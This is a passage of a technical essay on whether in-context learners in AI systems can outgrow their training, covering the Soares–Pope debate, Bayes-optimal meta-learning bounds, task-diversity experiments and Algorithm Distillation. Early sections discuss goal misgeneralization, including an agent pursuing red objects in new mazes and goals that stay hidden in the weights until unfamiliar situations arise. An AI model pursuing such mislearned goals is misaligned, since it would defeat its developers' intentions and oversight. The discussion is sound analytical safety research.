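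That concession weakens Kulveit's case, since one of the other conditions could have been the trigger, and AI development might also meet it suddenly. But his uncertainty doesn't help Soares much either, because a poorly understood event is weak support for a confident forecast. Kulveit is sceptical of drawing strong conclusions from human evolution in either direction.

He does see one inefficiency in present-day AI. If a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, what the model learned is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. The example doesn't show how much useful learning disappears this way.

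### AIs that improve their own data

The same dispute extends to future AI progress. Pope describes two routes to very fast progress: AIs that help to build AIs, and AIs that seek out useful data. Mowshowitz thinks both repeat what human culture did. He compares the first to people working out how to train other people, and the second to people creating material to teach their children. If many copies of an AI could do a human researcher's work at machine speed, he sees no reason why progress wouldn't speed up by orders of magnitude.

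Pope had already conceded that data refinement resembles culture more closely than AI research does, and that it is the riskier of the two because feedback loops could carry an AI away from human values. But he saw no store of wasted learning for it to release. In his later exchange with Mowshowitz he described how the process works:

1. Generate many outputs from a model.
2. Use some judge to pick the better ones. The judge might be a person, a program or another model.
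3. Train a new model on those outputs, and repeat.

The gains continue as long as the judge can recognize better work. The rules of chess determine who won, and a computer can check a formal proof. Scientific theories and military strategies have no quick and reliable judge, so Pope expects the scores to stop reflecting quality and the gains to stop. Mowshowitz worries that each new model would also inherit the judge's flaws and amplify them.

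This process stores its gains in the weights of the next model, so it is a form of outer training and not evidence that in-context learners are strong. It does suggest how a weak in-context learner could still matter, since a discovery made in one context could enter the training data and remain available after that context ends.

### From weak learning to safety

Suppose the optimists are right that inner learners stay weak. It would not follow that the systems containing them are safe. A system's score on its $n$th attempt at a task can be written as

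$$S_n = S_1 + G_n,$$

where $S_1$ is its score on the first attempt and $G_n$ is what it has gained from experience since. A limit on in-context learning is a limit on $G_n$. It says nothing about $S_1$, which can be very high if the weights already contain the skill. A system that scores 90 on its first attempt and never improves is a worse learner than one that climbs from 10 to 50, but it is far more capable throughout.

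Goals can also be learned entirely in training. The agent that heads for red objects can competently pursue the wrong thing in a new maze without learning anything there. Hubinger and colleagues aren't sure that a system needs search to have a coherent objective, so a network of tuned heuristics might have one. If most optimization takes place in training, the capabilities and goals are in the weights instead of the context, and they can be just as dangerous there.

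If inner learning were weak, developers could rely on capability tests for longer, because a system that barely improves in use is unlikely to discover a harmful strategy that it couldn't find during testing. They would still have to worry that unfamiliar situations could bring out harmful behavior already encoded in the weights.

Optimists reply that training produced the learned learner, and developers can inspect and change training. Pope argues that training a model to act a certain way in one circumstance mainly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He also expects alignment methods to keep working as AI improves. He pairs eight of these methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs, with eleven recent advances in capabilities, and expects no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings. He recommends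 that researchers test this prediction. Mowshowitz grants that the success of current methods is some evidence, but says the worry was always that they would fail at much higher levels of capability.

Pope also rejects the condom example. He thinks ancestral and modern humans are more like separate training runs than a single trained system that misbehaved in new conditions, because each brain learns afresh from its own surroundings. If he is right, Soares loses his best illustration, though not the argument about attractor wells. But Pope's view is less comforting if in-context learners turn out to be strong, because one set of weights could then go through many different "lifetimes" of experience, most of them after the developers had finished training.

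The optimists' reply helps more when an unwanted goal shows up in behaviour. Developers who suspect that an agent is chasing red objects can add blue doors to its training. Hubinger and colleagues give a harder case, in which a lamp turns on only when a button is pressed, and always ten seconds later. An agent that values button presses and one that values light behave identically there, so developers would have to change the environment or look inside the network to tell them apart. Pope makes an exception for methods that look inside, since he expects them to carry over less well between designs.

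### Where the two sides part

Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much autonomy an AI will have and how closely people will supervise it. He comes out mostly pessimistic. Much of the rest comes down to questions of fact:

1. Does training on more varied tasks produce a network that can learn new kinds of task, or one that recognizes variations on old ones? Hubinger and colleagues' toy model points to the first, and the meta-learning results on images point to the second.
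2. Can a network trained to imitate a learning algorithm reach a higher final score than that algorithm, or only reach the same score sooner?
3. How far back can an inner learner use its experience, and how distant are the results it acts for?
4. Do larger networks learn better in context, and does the improvement come smoothly or in jumps?
5. When a language model does well on an unfamiliar task, how much of its score comes from experience in context and how much was already in its weights?
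6. How does the optimization done in use compare with that done in training, and how much of what a system learns in use is kept?
7. When a system's abilities carry over to situations far from its training, do the goals it was trained to have carry over as well? Soares predicts that they won't, and Pope expects that they mostly will.

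## The limits set by training tasks and network depth

The claim that training data limits the inner learner has an exact mathematical version. It limits how well any learner can do on average over its training tasks, and it quantifies how much a learner loses when training gave it poor expectations. It is much less informative about unfamiliar tasks, and it does not address how long a network needs to work out an answer.

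### The best learner that training can produce

The mathematics is simplest for prediction. In the setting that Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, analyse, a task $M$ comes up with probability $p(M)$ and produces a sequence of observations $x$. The network gives that sequence a probability $q(x)$, and its loss is $-\log q(x)$, which is small for events it expected and large for events it thought unlikely. Outer training tries to minimize the average loss,

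$$L(q) = \sum_M p(M) \sum_x P(x \mid M)\,[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x P(x)\log q(x),$$

where $P(x) = \sum_M p(M)\,P(x \mid M)$ is the overall probability of the sequence across all tasks. Nobody tells the network which task produced a sequence, so only this overall probability matters. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, write the gap between a network and the best possible predictor as

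$$L(q) - L(P) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{q(x)} \geq 0.$$

The gap is zero only when $q$ equals $P$. The network's average loss can't fall below that of $P$, no matter how large the network is or how long it trains.

$P$ doesn't look like a learner, but it behaves like one when it predicts one observation at a time:

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_{<t})\, P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t}).$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is everything observed before step $t$, and $P(x_t \mid M, x_{<t})$ is the prediction for the next observation if the task is $M$. The term $P(M \mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the task is $M$ given the observations so far, and it is proportional to $p(M)$ times the probability of those observations under $M$. So the learner averages the predictions of all the tasks in its prior and shifts weight towards the ones that have predicted well. Statisticians call this average the posterior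 predictive distribution, and it is Bayes-optimal for prediction.

The starting weights $p(M)$, or prior, matter most when there is little evidence. Ortega and colleagues give the example of the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4. Counting gives 5 as the next number, but the formula $t^4 - 10t^3 + 35t^2 - 49t + 24$ fits the same four numbers and gives 29. A learner prefers 5 only because it gave counting a higher weight beforehand, and an in-context learner gets that weight from outer training.

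For a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the formula reduces to counting. After $h$ heads in $n$ flips, the probability of another head is $(h+1)/(n+2)$, so three heads and a tail give 4/6. Ortega and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to predict flips of such coins. Although nobody had programmed it to count, its memory states formed nearly the same pattern as a table of head and tail counts.

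In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory more widely, on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits whose optimal behaviour they could calculate. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task, and the networks' predictions and rewards were virtually indistinguishable from the optimal ones. Mikulik and colleagues also fitted mappings in both directions between the memory states of the network and those of the optimal learner, and found that each system could approximately reproduce the other's outputs. This is better evidence of a shared procedure than similar scores alone, though a flexible mapping can make two systems look more alike than they are.

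These tasks lasted only 20 steps and had compact solutions. Twenty coin flips have more than a million possible histories but only 21 possible counts of heads, so the network has very little to remember. Ortega and colleagues point out that without such shortcuts, the number of histories a network must tell apart can grow exponentially with the length of the trial. They also say that assuming training finds the optimum at all is a very strong assumption. RL² fell short of the best human-designed methods in long trials, so real learners can end up well below the optimum.

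How strong an in-context learner can become also depends on the distribution of its training tasks, which developers may never have specified. Ortega and colleagues show that a network with limited memory can become an in-context learner even when all its data comes from one continuous source. Its memory eventually returns to an earlier state, and the stretches of data between those returns act like separate tasks. They warn that developers can't easily control what such a network learns to learn. Language models are similar, since their tasks are implicit in the text.

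### What a poor prior costs

Suppose the true task is $M^*$ and outer training gave it weight $w$. The overall probability $P(x)$ is a sum over tasks that includes the term $w\,P(x \mid M^*)$, so it is at least as large as that term. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log P(x) \leq -\log P(x \mid M^*) + \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the learner's total loss. The first term on the right is the total loss of a predictor given the true task from the start. The learner's loss therefore exceeds that predictor's by at most $\log(1/w)$, however long the sequence is.

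For $w = 1/1000$, the limit is about 6.9 nats (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits). Over 1,000 observations, that averages less than 0.007 nats each. A weight of one in a million would only double the limit, to 13.8 nats. An ideal learner can therefore recover quickly from a prior that gave the truth very little weight. This weakens the hope that a model will be helpless at tasks that are rare in its training data.

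Real networks have more trouble with rare tasks, probably because outer training minimizes the average loss. A task that makes up one millionth of training contributes one millionth of its loss to that average, so fitting it barely lowers the average. The bound assumes a learner that gives the task its proper weight, so it doesn't apply to a network that has effectively ignored the task.

When $w$ is zero, $\log(1/w)$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears, though the learner may still succeed. Genewein and colleagues note that a network that learned about the whole range of coin biases can handle a coin whose exact bias never came up in training. Problems arise with "substantially" novel tasks, which need behaviour unlike that of any task in training. They add that it can be hard to judge whether a task is substantially novel for a frontier model, because nobody knows the model's training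 distribution explicitly.

Their own experiments show a subtler limit. Training can make some adjustments that reading can't, even on familiar material. They trained networks on coins of every bias, then searched for a short prefix, placed before the input, to adapt the network to a particular situation. With one method, which tunes the numbers fed into the network instead of choosing ordinary tokens, they found a prefix that gave optimal predictions for a single coin with bias 0.2. No prefix did so for an even mixture of coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, although training had covered both. Evidence about a coin narrows the network's predictions towards one bias, and no run of flips can restrict them to exactly two possible biases. Changing the weights could solve the problem. In this case, though, the unadapted network would still identify the coin after enough flips.

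The ceiling is less restrictive when the training distribution is broader. Ortega and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the tasks are all possible computer programs and a program of length $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. If the task were a 1,000-bit program, an ideal learner with this prior would have a total log loss at most 1,000 bits higher than if it had known the program in advance, whatever the program did. No computer can implement this learner exactly, but the example shows that being limited to Bayes-optimal performance on the training tasks isn't much of a restriction when those tasks are broad enough.

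### Counting what the inner learner has to find out

A room from the experiments of Laskin and colleagues shows how an agent can learn part of a task in training and the rest in context. The room is a 9-by-9 grid with one goal cell. The agent can't see which cell is the goal and has to infer it from the reward. *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) describes a version in which the agent can move in four directions or stay put, and earns a reward of 1 for each step it spends on the goal. Every episode lasts 20 steps, after which the agent returns to the middle.

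If all 81 cells are equally likely, the location of the goal contains

$$\log_2 81 \approx 6.3 \text{ bits}.$$

In a harder version, the agent must find an invisible key before an invisible door will open. There are $81^2 = 6{,}561$ combinations of key and door, so the agent needs about 12.7 bits of information to identify the right one. The bit counts for the two versions are again the negative base-2 logarithms of the prior weights, here 1/81 and 1/6,561.

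Everything else can come from outer training. A well-trained network already moves around efficiently, avoids searching the same cell twice, and returns to the goal once it has found it. A learner that started without these behaviors and had to pick one of five actions for each of the 81 cells would face $5^{81}$ possible policies, or about 188 bits' worth. It wouldn't need all 188 bits, because many of those policies reach the goal, but it would still have far more to determine than the location of one cell.

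This supports Pope's and Millidge's view that most of the learning happens in training. It also shows that counting bits is a poor way to judge the effect of in-context learning, since those 6.3 bits let the learner walk straight to a goal, never more than eight moves from the middle, instead of wandering around.

They also don't measure how long the learning takes. If the agent could ask any yes-or-no question, such as whether the goal is in the left half of the room, seven questions would always be enough to find it. But it can only check one cell at a time, and its first check yields less than 0.1 bit on average. Even a perfect searcher may need four full episodes to cover the room, because the cells around the middle one form four blocks of 4 by 5 and the agent can check one block per episode. The limit of $\log(1/w)$ applies to losses in prediction, and the reward lost to exploration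 can be much larger.

Chess is the opposite case because the rules are known and both players see the whole board, so there is no hidden fact about the task to learn. The weight $w$ is 1 and the prior cost is zero. Yet a program that searches through more moves usually plays better, because a player can know the rules without having worked out their consequences. The ceiling is calculated for a learner that has already worked out what each possible task implies. It limits what a learner can know about its task from a given amount of evidence, but doesn't determine how much the learner can improve by thinking longer.

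### Tasks outside the training distribution

Two studies in 2023 examined what happens when the guarantee no longer applies, and their results seem at first to conflict. Both gave small transformers pairs of numbers $(x, f(x))$ and had them predict $f$ at a new point.

Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023), in *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, trained networks on mixtures of function families. In one mixture of linear functions, half the functions used all 20 inputs and half used only two. The network trained on this mixture identified the kind of function from the examples in its context and did about as well as a network trained only on that kind. Networks trained on only one kind did poorly on the other.

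Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a network on straight lines and sine waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two. It did reasonably well when one part dominated, because a line or a sine wave alone was a good approximation. When both parts contributed substantially, its predictions became erratic. It could choose between the families it knew but couldn't combine them. It also predicted poorly on sine waves with frequencies that were extremely rare in training. The researchers concluded that the impressive abilities of in-context learners may owe more to the coverage of their training data than to any general ability to extrapolate.

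Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, reported a result more favourable to strong inner learners. Each task was a list of eight hidden coefficients, and the network had to predict a noisy sum of eight inputs weighted by those coefficients. They fixed the number of different tasks in training and compared the network with two ideal learners. The memorizer assumes the coefficients are one of the lists used in training, so it is Bayes-optimal for the training tasks. The generalizer allows for any coefficients, uses ridge regression, a standard statistical method, and is optimal for new tasks.

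With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorizer, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it became more like the generalizer. The effect of training longer on the same tasks also depended on their number. It made the network more like the memorizer below a threshold somewhere between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and more like the generalizer above it, where the network became close to optimal on tasks it had never seen.

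The network did this by failing to reach its training optimum. The memorizer still had a lower loss on the training tasks, so the ceiling holds. But the ceiling applies only to average performance on those tasks, and a network that falls short of it can do much better on other tasks than one that reaches it.

One explanation is that a general rule is simpler than a very long list. Memorizing 32,768 tasks means storing more than 260,000 coefficients, while ridge regression is a single procedure. Hubinger and colleagues made the same argument about mazes. Two other results fit this explanation. Adding layers to a small network raised the threshold, presumably because the network had more room to memorize, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it. Raventós and colleagues also checked whether the network was memorizing the tasks imprecisely. They blurred the memorizer's list by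 the amount that worked best on new tasks, and the network still outperformed the memorizer.

Another result suggests that task diversity doesn't have to grow as fast as the space of possible tasks. When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of coefficients from 8 to 16 to 32, the threshold rose from roughly $2^{14}$ to $2^{15}$ to $2^{16}$. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, so the training tasks at the threshold covered a rapidly shrinking part of it.

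Raventós and colleagues drew the training tasks and the new tasks from the same broad distribution, so the new tasks lay among the training tasks and had the same form. In the other study, the new tasks were sums of lines and sine waves, a form that training never included. Later work mostly studies cases between these two. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found the same shift from memorizing to generalizing in several versions of linear regression and of a task about drawing balls from urns.

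*When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) went further by leaving out a whole region of tasks. Its experiments drew the training coefficients from only some of the possible directions, within a region whose size was set by an angle. Once the angle reached about 120 degrees, the networks also worked in directions they had never trained on. Making the networks deeper hardly changed this threshold. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) analyzes a similar case mathematically and shows that diverse training can produce success on tasks that had zero probability in training. In its analysis, the network first learns the structure that the tasks share and then learns their differences much faster. In experiments, the results also held for transformers such as GPT-2.

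A network can learn a general method from a finite set of training tasks and apply it to tasks outside that set, so the data limit is wrong if it means that an inner learner can only recognize tasks from its training. But none of these regression experiments provides the serious counterexample described earlier, a network that starts near chance on a kind of task far from its training and learns it from experience. The successful transfers were to new coefficients in a familiar kind of equation. Laskin and colleagues tried a comparable shift in trial-and-error learning, using bandits that reversed the pattern of rewards from training.

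It is also unclear how far any of this applies to language models. Raventós and colleagues say that it is hard to divide a large collection of text into tasks, and harder still to measure how diverse those tasks are. They suggest that moderate diversity may be enough for language models to solve tasks quite unlike their training text. This is plausible, but it goes well beyond the evidence from regression with eight coefficients.

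### Computation per step

The network's depth sets a second limit. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many operations at once, but an operation that needs one layer's result has to happen in a later layer. The 12-layer networks of Yadlowsky and colleagues therefore had 12 rounds of computation for each prediction, however hard it was.

Suppose a network is given a shuffled list in which each entry names another entry, and it must output the entry reached after 500 hops. If each layer follows one hop, 12 layers can follow only 12 hops. A faster method is for the first layer to compute where two hops lead from every entry, the second to combine those results into four hops, and so on, so that 12 layers cover 4,096 hops. Depth is therefore most limiting when a calculation has no shortcut of this kind, or when the shortcut needs more parallel work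 than the network has room for. Looking ahead in chess is an example of the second case, because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move.

If in-context learning were gradient descent, depth would limit how many learning steps a network could take. Groups led by Akyürek and von Oswald showed that a transformer with suitable weights can process its examples as if it were training a small internal model by gradient descent. In von Oswald's construction, each simplified attention layer performs one step. Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that ordinary language models learn in context by something like fine-tuning themselves. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) objects that in a model the size of LLaMa-7B, von Oswald's construction would require some weight matrices to be more than 99.99 percent zeros,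 which real ones aren't. It adds that the order of the examples affects in-context learning but not gradient descent on the whole set, and that in-context learning and gradient descent changed LLaMa-7B's outputs in different ways. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) re-examined Dai and colleagues' similarity measures and found that untrained networks, which can't learn in context, often scored about as high as trained ones. Transformers can implement gradient descent in simple settings, but there is little evidence that language models normally learn in context that way.

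Written reasoning loosens the depth limit because each token a language model writes is fed back into its first layer. A 12-layer model that writes 500 tokens before answering can perform up to 6,000 layer computations in sequence instead of 12. It can follow the shuffled list one hop at a time, or write down a chess move and the likely reply, then continue from there.

The extra rounds aren't as good as 6,000 layers. As Deutch and colleagues stress, each layer can use only the output of the layers below it. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the bottom layer only as the token the model has just written, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one token carries less than 16 bits. The model has to write out its longer calculations, which fills its context, and models tend to use long contexts less efficiently. Mistakes also build up: if each of 100 steps has a 99 percent chance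 of being right, the whole chain has only a 37 percent chance, unless the model detects and corrects its errors.

More thinking helps a learner work out the consequences of what it already knows. A chess player can keep improving its choice of move without any new information. An agent in the dark room may plan a better search by thinking before its first step, but however long it thinks, it will still need to visit cells to find the goal.

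## Whether in-context learners beat the algorithms they were trained on

The optimistic argument assumes that a network trained to imitate a source algorithm rarely beats it. In the main test case, Algorithm Distillation, the network learned faster than its source algorithm but settled at a slightly lower score. Some later networks settled at scores well above those in their training data, after their designers changed how they produced the data or what the network had to predict.

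### How Algorithm Distillation works

Laskin and colleagues built their learner in three steps:

1. They drew many tasks at random and trained a separate copy of the source algorithm on each, from scratch, until it converged. They saved each copy's learning history, which is the full sequence of observations, actions and rewards from its first clumsy attempts to its last skilled ones.
2. They trained a transformer to predict the source's next action from the history before it, using stretches of history several episodes long.
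3. They froze the transformer's weights and put it in a new task with an empty context. Its own actions and their results then filled the context, and the oldest steps dropped out once it was full.

The second step minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\big(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\big),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action the source took at step $t$ of task $n$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed at that step, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history up to then. The formula has no term for reward, so outer training never directly pushes the network to score well. The network improves in use because the behaviour it imitates improves. To predict the source accurately at every stage, it has to pick up from the context how good the source already is and what slightly better behaviour comes next.

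A control experiment showed that the training data have to include the learning process. Laskin and colleagues gave the same transformer equally long contexts but trained it only on records of agents that were already experts. On new tasks, its scores stayed flat or fell in three of the four main environments and rose only slightly in the other. Experts that already know where the goal is don't search for it, so the transformer had no examples of searching to imitate.

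Those four environments were the 9-by-9 dark room, its key-and-door version, a 17-by-17 room that gives only one reward per episode, and Watermaze. In Watermaze, the agent sees a three-dimensional pool through small first-person colour images and has to find a hidden platform that could be anywhere. For the dark rooms, Laskin and colleagues collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that runs many copies of an agent at once. For Watermaze, they collected 4,000 from a version of DQN, which is best known for learning Atari games. They trained the transformer with 5 random seeds and tested each trained model with 20, so every reported score averages 100 runs. A run lasted 1,000 episodes in the dark rooms and 160 in Watermaze.

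The network learned in context in all four environments. In the key-and-door room it came close to the best possible score, although training had covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. Laskin and colleagues trained RL² for a billion steps as a rough upper bound on what a learner of this kind could reach. Algorithm Distillation matched RL²'s final score in the dark rooms and came within 13 percent of it in Watermaze.

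The number of training tasks mattered a great deal. Networks trained on 18 or fewer key-and-door tasks didn't learn in context at all on new ones. Those trained on 37 to 151 tasks learned a little, and the best networks had trained on 1,212 or 2,424. The regression network of Raventós and colleagues also needed enough different training tasks before it could handle new ones.

### The bandit with reversed rewards

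Laskin and colleagues also tested breadth, using bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. Rewards were more likely to be under odd-numbered arms 95 percent of the time during training, and under even-numbered arms 95 percent of the time in the test. The source algorithm was UCB (upper confidence bound), a classic method that picks the arm whose payoff could plausibly be highest, so it keeps trying arms it has little data on.

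Algorithm Distillation and RL² both learned reliably on bandits like those in training. On the reversed bandits, Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as UCB, while RL² and the network trained on experts failed.

A likely reason is that RL² trains on reward, so it benefits from learning that odd arms are usually better. A Bayes-optimal learner for the training tasks would have used this pattern, but UCB doesn't use an arm's number. The network that imitated UCB therefore learned a procedure that didn't depend on the pattern, and it lost little when the pattern changed.

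This counts against a strong version of the data limit, under which an inner learner can do well only when the statistics of its tasks match those in training. But the new tasks were still ten-armed bandits, and the network did slightly worse than UCB. Its ability to handle different tasks came from the source algorithm and was no broader than that algorithm's.

### Why the network learns faster than its source

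In its main experiments, Algorithm Distillation needed much less experience on a new task than A3C or DQN did, partly because of how the experimenters counted experience. A3C ran 100 copies of the agent, called actors, which explored the same task in parallel and shared what they learned. Suppose, for illustration, that the actors need a million steps in total to master a room. Each actor takes only 10,000 of those steps, but its record still runs from clumsy to skilled because it learns from what the other 99 find. Laskin and colleagues saved each actor's record separately, so a network that reproduces one record can reach the same skill in about 10,000 steps with no other actors running.

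They obtained a similar gain from a source algorithm with a single actor. They ran it on 2,048 key-and-door tasks for 2,000 episodes each and kept every tenth episode. In the shortened records, each episode improves on the last by as much as the source had improved over ten. The network trained on these records learned much faster than the source.

Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, derive a formula that helps to explain when such gains are possible. A network that minimizes the imitation loss perfectly follows

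$$\pi^*(a_t \mid x_t) = \sum_M P(M \mid x_t)\, P(a_t \mid x_t, M),$$

where $x_t$ is the context, $M$ is a possible task, and $P(a_t \mid x_t, M)$ is the probability that the source would take action $a_t$ on that task after that history. This has the same form as the optimal predictor in the previous section, with the source's next action in place of the next observation. The ideal imitator works out which task it is probably facing and does what the source would do there.

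If the context contains all the data the source used, the source's actions depend on the task $M$ only through that context. The last factor is then the same for every $M$, the sum reduces to the source's own rule, and the imitator is exactly as fast and as good as the source. The imitator can do better only when the context leaves out some of the source's data, for example when it records only one of 100 actors or one episode out of ten. It then has to predict actions that depend on experience it can't see, which it can do because it has learned from many other tasks what that experience usually leads to. A3C needs many rewards to shift its weights towards a goal, but a network trained on many such rooms may need only one reward to infer where the goal is.

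Leaving out more episodes can't shorten the search for that first reward, though. If so many are left out that no searching remains in the training data, the network ends up like the one trained only on expert data.

The speed also depends on extensive outer training. The single-actor experiment used about 4.1 million episodes (2,048 × 2,000) of the source's experience, or up to 205 million steps. This fits Millidge's account of amortised optimization.

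The network can also build on experience from a partly trained policy, which the algorithm it was trained on can't do. Laskin and colleagues filled its context with part of a learning history from a new task, taken at stages where the policy ranged from nearly random to nearly expert. The network improved on the policy from every stage until it was close to optimal, and it got there sooner when the starting policy was better. The network trained on experts mostly maintained the level of performance in its context.

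### The lower final score

With enough experience, the source algorithm slightly outperformed the network. Laskin and colleagues note that the comparison isn't quite even, because the source algorithm has separate weights for every task, while the network uses one fixed set for all of them.

The premise that an imitator rarely beats its source is therefore wrong about sample efficiency. The result is consistent with the premise about asymptotic performance, but the test was weak because the source was trained to convergence on tasks it could solve well, which left the imitator almost no room to score higher. A better test would use a source that levels off far below the best possible score.

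Ma and colleagues also studied the key-and-door room, using PPO, another standard reinforcement learning algorithm, as the source. PPO did poorly because rewards there are so rare. Both Algorithm Distillation and the team's version of it, which compresses old experience to save space in the context, scored lower than two methods given extra information, such as the optimal actions. Ma and colleagues describe their networks as constrained by the source, as expected from the premise.

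### Data from one algorithm, answers from another

A source algorithm normally gathers the experience that the network takes as input and supplies the actions that the network learns to predict. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023) gives a theory that separates these roles, with a "context algorithm" that gathers the experience and an "expert algorithm" that supplies the actions. One special case of the theory is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), which Lee, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

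To make a training example for DPT, the experimenters draw a task and collect a dataset $D$ of experience on it, which may come from an agent that acts at random. They then pick a state $s$ and look up the optimal action $a^*$ for that state. The transformer learns to predict that action by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} -\log M_\theta(a^* \mid s, D_j)\right],$$

where $D_j$ is the first $j$ steps of the dataset, so the network practises with both little evidence and a lot.

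The trained network explores, even though nothing in this training rewards exploration. If it faces five arms that are equally likely to be the best and has no data yet, its best prediction is 20 percent for each. Lee and colleagues have the network pick each action at random according to its predicted probabilities, so at first it tries all five arms about equally. As rewards come in, the probabilities shift towards the better arms and the network explores less. Choosing each action with the probability that it is the best one is a well-known strategy called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling for bandits. Lee and colleagues prove that DPT is equivalent to posterior sampling if the training is slightly modified and the network fits its training distribution exactly.

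On ordinary five-armed bandits, DPT matched UCB and Thompson sampling. In linear bandits, each arm's average payoff depends on a set of features in a way that differs from task to task, so pulling one arm also gives information about others. Lee and colleagues gathered the training data for these tasks with a form of Thompson sampling that treats the arms as unrelated. DPT clearly outperformed that algorithm and nearly matched LinUCB, which receives the features in advance.

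Their theory explains the size of the advantage in terms of regret, which is the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantees over $K$ pulls are

$$d\sqrt{K} \ \text{ for DPT} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{|\mathcal{A}|K} \ \text{ for ordinary Thompson sampling},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of arms. With 10 features and 10,000 arms, DPT's bound is ten times lower. These are upper bounds, so actual regret can be smaller for either.

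DPT can beat the algorithm that gathered its data because that algorithm supplies only evidence, while the optimal actions DPT learns to imitate come from another source. Lee and colleagues show that, in their idealized setting, the choice of gathering algorithm makes no difference to the trained network, provided that each algorithm picks its actions using only what it has observed and that the alternatives cover the same possible data. DPT still can't beat the optimal actions it imitates.

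The same difference shows up in a 10-by-10 dark room with 80 training goals and 20 new ones. Lee and colleagues gave DPT a record of random behaviour that had earned an average of 1.1, and DPT then earned 61.5. When the record contained a step onto the goal, DPT went straight there. Algorithm Distillation did well when given expert records but worse than DPT when given random ones. It had learned to improve on the behaviour in its context rather than to act optimally, so after random records it did only slightly better than random.

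Training on optimal actions, however, requires someone to solve every training task beforehand. This is easy when the experimenters chose the bandit's payoffs or placed the goal in the room themselves. It isn't possible for tasks that nobody knows how to do well, where a learner that surpassed its teachers would matter most.

Lee and colleagues tested a weaker substitute. They trained PPO for 1,000 episodes on each of the 80 rooms, then used its records as the data and its learned policy as the source of the answers. This version of DPT did about as well as the original and better than Algorithm Distillation trained on the same PPO data. Algorithm Distillation predicted what PPO did next, while DPT predicted what PPO had learned to do by the end of its training. Training on what the source eventually learned can teach a network to skip most of the source's slow progress, but this result doesn't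 show that the network can exceed the source's final policy.

DPT also depends on its training tasks. If no task comes up more than $C$ times as often in testing as in training, Lee and colleagues' bound on regret grows by at most a factor of $C$. This guarantee is much weaker than the logarithmic one for an ideal predictor, and neither covers tasks that had no chance of appearing in training.

### Histories made from noise

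Producing learning histories may not require a source algorithm. In *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues generated them by adding noise to a single fixed policy. At every step, the agent acted at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise followed the policy. They gradually lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1, so the records looked like those of an agent that was learning, although the policy never changed. A transformer trained on these records learned in context on new goals.

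They then lowered the quality of the data by stopping before $\varepsilon$ reached zero, so even the best behaviour in the records was well short of optimal. The network still ended up far above it:

| Environment | Best policy in the data | Network's score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 6.36 | 14.08 |
| Key and door | 1.0 | 1.74 |
| Watermaze | 0.52 | 0.92 |

The dark room policy scored 40 percent of the optimum, so the optimum is about 15.9 and the network reached nearly 90 percent of it. For comparison, Zisman and colleagues also tried plain imitation of the same policies, which didn't generalize to new tasks. The scores are averages over only three training seeds, but the gains are large.

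This is the clearest case so far of a network that ends up performing better than the behaviour it imitated. It weakens the premise less than it seems to, because of where the data came from. In the two dark rooms, the underlying policy was a program that knew the goal's location and walked to it, making only random mistakes. If half its actions are random and there are five to choose from, it makes the intended move 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time. A network that leans towards the most common action will therefore drop most of the mistakes, which probably explains much of the improvement. If the policy had a consistent fault, such as always stopping one cell short of the goal, the data would give the network no way to correct it.

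The pace of the artificial improvement also mattered. In the key-and-door room, Zisman and colleagues spread the decline in noise over anywhere from 200 to 10,000 episodes per task, keeping the total amount of data the same. The network did best at 2,000. A faster decline probably left too little exploration in the data, and a slower one may have made the improvement too gradual for the network to detect.

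Noise also cannot fully replace real learning. *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the noise method in a version of the dark room that adds safety costs, and the network failed to generalize to environments outside its training distribution. The paper attributes this to artificial histories that don't reflect how a learner behaves. That is plausible, since an agent that learns to avoid a hazard changes its behaviour specifically around that hazard, while fading noise makes all its behaviour more reliable at once.

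### Giving more weight to good actions

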